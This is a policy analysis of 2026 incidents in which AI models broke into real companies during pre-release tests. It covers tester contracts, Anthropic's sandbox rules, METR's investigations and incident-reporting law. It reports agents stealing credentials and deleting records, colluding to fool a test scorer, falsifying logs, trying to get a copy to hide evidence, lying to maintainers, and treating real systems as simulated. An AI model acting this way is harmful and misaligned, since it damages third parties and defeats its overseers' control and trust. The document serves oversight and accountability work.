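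Some affected parties will want to give their own account of an incident, as Hugging Face did. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a tester doesn't give either of them the right to stop an affected party that didn't sign it.

### What contracts let a tester say

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

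OpenAI evidently did not use its review to remove bad news from the published post. The post reported that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same test software. It also mentioned incidents, which OpenAI had shared with METR, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's legal rights went further than the informal understanding, however. METR could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on already public information, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on anything else. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it thought developers' reviews for sensitive details were reasonable and called the arrangement an excellent step forward.

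Under that distinction, almost all of the record of an incident during a test would be restricted. An informal understanding is also most likely to fail when a disclosure would be seriously damaging, because the developer then has the most to gain from using its formal rights.

Testers have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, known as AEF-1, has explained how it follows it:

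- SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- It sends developers a draft so that they can point out confidential business information for redaction.
- Developers have no authority to redact results in order to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.
- When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.
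- It discloses its funding and never accepts money that depends on the results.

Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and by correcting errors publicly.

SecureBio, like METR, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio's rule on redactions closely resembles METR's informal understanding with OpenAI, but METR says its contract gave OpenAI more power than that understanding did. A tester's published principles don't change a contract it has already signed, so the rule on redactions protects readers only if the developer has accepted it in writing. A tester can refuse to sign a contract that lacks the rule, but it may then lose access to the model.

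These rules cover findings and don't say what to do when the test itself harms someone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), has the same limit. It recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, and lists the test's purpose, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest as information to share. A tester could report all of these without disclosing that the model had broken into a company.

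The simplest remedy would be a separate clause for incidents. It could let the tester immediately warn affected parties and other users of a shared environment without the developer's approval. The detailed public report would still go through the usual review. Developers would keep most of the protection they want, because a company can replace stolen passwords without knowing the model's benchmark scores.

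### New terms for outside testers

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They apply in full where partners run cyber tests with their own software or environments, and Anthropic says that it follows them internally too. The main requirements are:

- **Isolation.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
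- **A trial escape.** Before the real runs, the tester has the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to get out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the model can complete the challenge, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes.
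- **A stated scope.** Every prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Most items on this list address a specific failure from the summer. Verification would probably have caught Irregular's open connection, and checking that the task was solvable should have exposed AISI's faulty prompt. The list doesn't cover the name clash, but a shared name does little harm if the model can't reach the real company.

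The requirements also put most of the work on the tester, which is slightly at odds with Anthropic's promise to treat the fixes as its own. Anthropic wants partners to carry out the trial escape "at length", but Irregular normally has two or three days to deliver its results. Unless developers also allow more time, a contractor will have to choose between checking thoroughly and reporting on time. Small non-profits may struggle with the cost. As worded, the request also covers government institutes that test pre-release models this way, so a developer is setting conditions for the bodies that are supposed to examine it. These conditions are reasonable, but a developer could set others to keep out a tester it found inconvenient.

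The published practices end with the monitor stopping the run and alerting a person. They don't specify whom that person should call, how quickly, or who should contact the owner of a system the model has attacked. Private contracts may cover this. If they don't, a tester could follow every published practice and still face the same uncertainty as in July.

OpenAI's plans went further on this point. In its August post, it promised to review how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" (escalation means passing a problem to someone with the authority to act on it). OpenAI gave no date beyond "the coming weeks".

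A month later, OpenAI made a related promise after outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and said it would publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The clearer escalation it had promised earlier would get a tester's warning to the right person at OpenAI sooner, but that person would still need a rule for deciding when to tell the public.

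## Independent investigation after an incident

An organisation that reports its own incident decides which records to search, what to ask and how to interpret the answers. An outside investigator can redo some of this work with less of a stake in the result. The 2026 incidents led METR to agree to at least two such investigations. Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident produced a public report in four weeks. The other covers the break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out from Irregular's environments. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on that investigation.

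### What an outsider adds and needs

An outside investigator can improve a company's account of an incident before starting work. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. To answer a request for all the relevant records, a company has to work out what the full set includes, which it may not do when searching for its own purposes.

Outsiders may also ask different questions. METR published a proposal for investigating incidents on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

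An investigator needs full transcripts to answer those questions, because excerpts contain only what the developer thought important. Interviews with staff help the investigator find out how the developer assembled the records and what might be missing. With access to the model, the investigator can return it to a point in the transcript, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently. The developer will want to remove trade secrets and anything useful to attackers, so it and the investigator need to agree beforehand on what it may cut and whether to tell readers about the cuts.

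Developers have some reason to be careful about what information they share outside the company. In August, METR disclosed that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms and weaknesses of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

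| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Dates | Agreement on 29 July, report on 26 August |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 |
| Scope | Seven questions, settled in advance |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up |
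| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Access to the models | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Approval | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

At first the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection would tend to leave out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the team substantially revised its report as a result.

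Wijk and colleagues also tested whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that they could see only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. Other investigators could easily copy this check. It isn't fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the messages too, but it is much better than taking a company's word that it has handed over everything.

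The investigators revealed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had reported that its models broke in to steal the test's answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

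However, the scope left out a great deal. OpenAI set the period under review at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its internal investigation and repairs were adequate. The resulting independent account of the agents' actions contained very little about the company's, so readers could not learn from it whether OpenAI should have acted on the warnings it had in May. METR returned to one of the excluded subjects in October, when it reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

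Another limitation is that three people can't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The team delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its records. The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified parts of the log in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests.

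OpenAI's right to redact the report seems to have done little harm. According to the report's opening statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One noted redaction concerns how the company trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, which led the investigators to change its structure, emphasis and tone in places. Readers can't see what changed, although changes in emphasis can matter as much as missing facts.

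### Anthropic's terms and the missing reports

Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended "by mutual agreement." Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR cannot extend the agreement without Anthropic's consent. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for the kind of wider pattern that the OpenAI investigation had to ignore. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The announcement did not specify who could remove material from the final report, or what they could remove.

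Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended by early November. METR's updates up to 23 November included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing on the break-ins, so probably either the investigation has overrun or METR is still preparing its report. The updates also included no review of the UK AI Security Institute's incident, more than three months after AISI said it planned one with METR.

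METR's other work for Anthropic suggests what a report might look like. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team working in the company's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over the team's conclusions. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

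Formal rights were a poor guide to what Anthropic removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic cut nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

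Much of the difference arises because the earlier review drew only on a risk report, while the later one drew on confidential details of how Anthropic does research. An investigation of the break-ins would fall somewhere in between. Describing what a model did to an outside company would reveal few trade secrets, but explaining why it did so might require describing its training. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. The same right would be valuable in an incident report.

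### How Anthropic tested its July explanation

In July, Anthropic based its claim about what its models believed on what they had written in their reasoning. By September, the company had also replayed the transcripts with altered evidence, interrupted them to ask the models questions, and used tools designed to read a model's internal state. How well the claim held up differed for each of the three models.

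It did worst for Mythos 5 in the PyPI run. Separate copies of the model, shown the output one piece at a time, judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. The original model made that judgment only about 1% of the time during the run. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the other 27%.

That shows bias, but a biased belief can still be sincere. The replays were a better test of whether the belief was driving the behaviour. Anthropic added realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking only because it thought nothing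 was real, the second share should have fallen as the first rose.

Telling the model explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it. Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

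The July explanation fits the unreleased research model better. This model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It was biased too, taking 31% of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real, while a separate copy took 66% of the same evidence that way. But it seems to have been looking for a way to stop the task. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

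Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company it was attacking was real, but 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding a registration record for a business several years old only reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the real site from 69% to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Telling this model what it may attack is therefore much more effective than telling it that the internet is real.

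Because of these results, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, but it did not accuse the models of lying. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and tools for reading the model's internal states showed only weak signs of hidden doubt.

In one experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the task's scope immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The PyPI run had almost 1,900 actions, so stating the scope in the prompt at the start of a long test may not be enough.

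Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and other AI models graded many of the results. The company could not check every grade by hand, and it says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Repeating the replays requires access to the model, which is a good reason for METR to have it.

### The incident that the first search missed

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times.

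Eventually the model found the open internet connection and got into a third party's machine. It used a password stored there to take administrator control, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings, and read personal information about one person. In nearly everything it wrote, the model treated these machines as part of the exercise. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

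Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three because the model tried to stop and its training has changed a lot since then. Anthropic had not yet examined the incident in the same depth, and METR is to investigate it with the others. The incident also changes how the blame looks, because Anthropic's own abort command was broken and a working one might have prevented the break-in. In July, the main technical fault was in a partner's environment.

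### The October follow-up on Mythos 5

AISI's incident still had no published outside review in October, but AISI and Anthropic had each examined it again. AISI's researchers ran simulated replays, a different test from Anthropic's, and the results support Anthropic's September conclusion about biased reasoning. Anthropic found the password guessing when it read more runs from AISI's test.

AISI was thus checking Anthropic's model, and Anthropic was checking AISI's test. This partly substitutes for an independent investigator, because neither has much reason to protect the other's work, although AISI does depend on Anthropic for access to new models.

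Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did serious harm much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, but this difference is harder to explain. Anthropic thinks improved training is part of the reason. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It released the version without them because its employees found it much more usable, and it now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

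The test itself could also explain some of the improvement. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate of harm might therefore reflect better judgement, or the simulation might have seemed more convincing to them. The newer models were less likely to act harmfully even when they had concluded that the environment was simulated, which favours better judgement. But Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better because of it.

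A tester with no stake in the training could help settle the question. AISI would be an obvious candidate, but ITPro reported that the institute had been left out of testing Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Critics doubt that METR can hold a company to account when the company decides whether to give it access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have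 to withdraw from the work if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

METR has a reasonable answer to concerns about financial ties. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators also bar them from holding equity in the company. Friendships are harder to deal with, because the people who understand these models well enough to investigate them tend to know the people who build them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring the experience of having been attacked by a developer's models. METR may therefore not remain the main outside group.

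The criticism about staffing is largely right. Three people had six days to investigate an incident involving more than a thousand agents, and they wrote openly that they had to leave much of the work to an unreliable AI model. A team of six with continuing access to Anthropic can do more, but it must also assess the company's other risks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public. She was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, and was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could check, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger of losing control of AI. If the evidence were public, METR's independence would matter less, since people with no ties to the industry could examine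 the same material and disagree. The November redactions suggest that developers will resist publishing evidence that relates to their research.

METR has no good answer to the objection that its access can be revoked. At OpenAI, it could not choose the dates or the full range of questions, and it returned for the second and third visits because OpenAI invited it. A government accident investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation. METR can publish the terms of its access, as it did at OpenAI, so that readers know which questions the developer excluded.

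## What the law requires developers to report

No AI law clearly required Anthropic to tell a regulator that one of its models had broken into a real company's database. The EU and three American states require developers to report serious incidents, but the states define these so narrowly that a model can attack a stranger's systems, take passwords and delete records without the attack counting as a serious incident. EU law is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models in testing. Older laws on hacking and personal data don't mention AI models but may be more relevant to these break-ins.

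### Who must report, and by when

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful models on the EU market. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. The Act defines a serious incident by its result:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
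- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires the report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta did not, as Euronews (2026) reported. Meta must therefore report incidents under the Act, but is not bound by the Code's deadlines.

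The state laws use a different term, "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that California, New York and Illinois define it identically. The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
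- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

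These laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads each of the three laws as covering any developer whose models people in that state can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

| Law | Trigger | Report goes to | Deadline | Start |
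|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, sorted by type | AI Office | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches; 15 for the serious harms above | Applies to companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
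| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |

California and Illinois also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

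California's was therefore the only one of the three state laws in force during the summer's incidents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays some duties further, including annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

### The database break-in under each law

The name-clash case, the most damaging of Anthropic's incidents, is a useful test of these definitions. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, users' email addresses and chat histories from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July.

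| Legal test | Words that decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States: weights | "model weights"; "death or bodily injury" | Not met |
| States: catastrophe | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Not met |
| States: loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | Not met |
| States: deception | "against the frontier developer" | Probably not met |
| EU Act: serious harm | "Serious"; fundamental rights | Arguable, because of the personal data |
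| EU Code: cybersecurity breach | "Cybersecurity breach" | Probably met, if the duty applies at all |
| EU Act: scope | "Placed on the market" | Depends on when the runs took place |

The incident comes closer to the catastrophe category than the table suggests. California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what Opus 4.7 did. The incident falls outside the definition only because of its scale. It involved a database with a few hundred rows, and the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold.

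The loss-of-control category applies only when someone is injured. Lawyers could dispute whether Anthropic had lost control of a model that was working on its task, but the category would not apply either way because nobody was hurt.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require physical injury or an enormous loss. Opus 4.7 behaved badly, but it is hard to call this deceiving Anthropic, because the model used a connection that was already open, wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and had no live monitoring to evade during the test.

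The same words cover a model that deceives members of the public only if it also deceives its developer. They would probably exclude the worst run in the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 lied to the maintainers of a software project and not to Anthropic.

Arnold and Llerena found it harder to decide whether the Hugging Face breach fell under the deception category. OpenAI's models had got past the company's restrictions during a test designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. They thought the hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk. They also criticised the law's order of steps, because a developer must know whether its model was deceptive to know whether it must report, but often can't tell until someone has investigated.

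If the database break-in had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 8 August, nine days after Anthropic's public post on 30 July. The 72-hour deadline that applies in Illinois from January would have fallen on 27 July, three days before the post. Neither deadline would have shortened the long period before detection, because both start only when the developer learns of the incident.

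The type of harm is less of an obstacle under EU law. Chat histories and email addresses are personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so Anthropic might have had to report the incident on that ground if the users were in Europe. The incident fits more easily into the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's own definition doesn't mention such breaches, so a developer could argue that the Code goes further than the law. Five days from 24 July would have been 29 July.

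Anthropic's legal duty to report could depend on whether Opus 4.7 was on the EU market during the four runs. Readers could not tell from Anthropic's July post, which dated only the earliest of its three incidents, to April.

Whether a model has been released matters much less in the American states. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by how much computing power went into training it, and requires developers to report any critical safety incident involving such a model, including one that happens during a test. The law excludes outside evaluation from its definition of "deploy", but this affects only the documents a developer must publish when it releases a model.

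### What the tester has to report

The state AI laws put the reporting duty on whoever trained the model, and the EU law puts it on the provider. None of them puts it on a tester. Irregular had built the faulty environment and knew which customers it affected, but it had not trained any of the models. A government tester falls outside the Illinois law for a further reason, because the law defines a "person" to include companies and non-governmental organisations.

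An incident can go unreported for weeks without anyone breaking the law, because the Illinois deadline runs from the moment "the frontier developer" learns the relevant facts. If a contractor discovers an incident and takes three weeks to mention it, the developer still has its full 72 hours. The contract between them has to require the contractor to tell the developer promptly.

Testers can report voluntarily through channels that California and Illinois must set up for both developers and the public. The authorities must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A tester with a confidentiality agreement would need to check it before reporting. The contract extract that OpenAI has published permits disclosures that the law requires, which don't include voluntary reports.

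### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and OpenAI had not released the main model. He calls the gap structural because developers do their most demanding tests before release. He points out that aviation has avoided this problem by having independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

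A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That reading also places unreleased models outside Article 55, because they don't count as general-purpose models at all.

The Commission takes a broader view. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews interview with an unnamed Commission official, who said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't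 apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a model had been put into service because it escaped a test.

There are at least three ways round the exemption, and they depend on different facts:

- **A released model took part.** The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. This argument is stronger for tests that used only released models, since Sol played only a small part in that attack.
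- **The test took place in the real world.** The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act has in mind planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, so an accidental internet connection fits poorly. A test that a developer had deliberately connected to the internet would fit better.
- **The failure was in risk assessment.** People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. This would let the Commission examine the incidents without first proving that a developer had missed a reporting deadline.

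Scannell's reading seems closer to the text for an unreleased model. It is less convincing for a product already on the market, because the exemption covers activity before release, and further testing doesn't undo a release. Outside testers examine both kinds of model, sometimes in the same exercise, so the same mistake could be reportable for one developer and exempt for another.

OpenAI does not seem to have relied on the exemption to avoid reporting. It notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. A company can file such a report as a precaution without accepting that the law requires it, so these filings don't settle the argument.

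### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters article, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and at the end of that month it sent its first formal requests for information to leading developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

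In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Their location matters because the Commission's argument depends on an effect on the EU market. Anthropic hasn't named the affected companies publicly, so outsiders can't judge whether its incidents had such an effect.

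On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies.

A formal investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company would first see the Commission's preliminary findings and could respond in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of a model is also "finable on its own".

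The reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Meta's and Google's models also broke into companies during tests. This may be justified, since the Hugging Face breach was the largest incident and Google's became public much later. But OpenAI and Anthropic also published more about their incidents than Meta and Google did, so a developer deciding whether to disclose an incident could easily conclude that publishing more makes an investigation more likely. The Commission could weaken that impression by asking every developer whose model was involved the same questions.

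### Hacking and data-protection law

Laws against hacking apply to any person or company and have no exemption for AI research, so a tester can't defend itself by arguing that it didn't train the model. A human employee who did what Opus 4.7 did could have faced prosecution.

An intrusion by a model would be harder to prosecute. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. A model isn't a legal person, and the engineers at Anthropic and Irregular thought the test was offline, so it would be hard to show that any of them meant to enter the company's systems. The summer's publicity may make ignorance a weaker defence in future, particularly for an organisation that knows a test is connected to the internet and runs it anyway.

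Civil claims are a more realistic risk, since a claimant suing for negligence needs to prove carelessness and loss but not criminal intent. An affected company could sue the developer, the tester or both. The contract between the developer and the tester might decide which of them eventually pays, but it would not prevent the company from suing either.

Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and The Record could not establish at that time whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios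 report cited by Bot Mutiny.

Hacking laws punish an intrusion but generally don't require the intruder to report it. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to say little, because a detailed public account could help someone suing the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires an organisation responsible for personal data to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

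In the database example, this duty would fall first on the company that Opus 4.7 broke into, if the GDPR applied to it. The company would have had to tell a regulator, and perhaps its users, about an attack that it had not noticed and that someone else's model had carried out. If it first heard from Anthropic on 27 July, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its post. By then it would have needed to know whose data the model had taken, and the best evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts.

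The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly points out that in both the Anthropic and the Hugging Face incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. The firm advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's environment and spread to theirs. That advice helps Anthropic's customers, but not a company whose only connection to a test is a coincidence of name.

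Anthropic and Irregular may have data-protection duties of their own, because a transcript of the break-in can contain the stolen emails and chats. Deleting the emails and chats would protect the users but could also destroy evidence that the affected company or an investigator needs. It is safer to restrict access to the original transcript and remove personal details from any copy they share externally.

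### The Senate letter to Meta

American federal law has no general duty to report AI incidents of this kind. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester sent Meta a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Besides asking when Meta had told the affected organisations, the senator put three other questions about disclosure:

- Did Meta notify any federal agency, and if so, which one, when and with what information?
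- Does it have a standard process for notifying and helping affected organisations, and did it follow that process?
- Had any Meta model previously gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and why had Meta not disclosed this?

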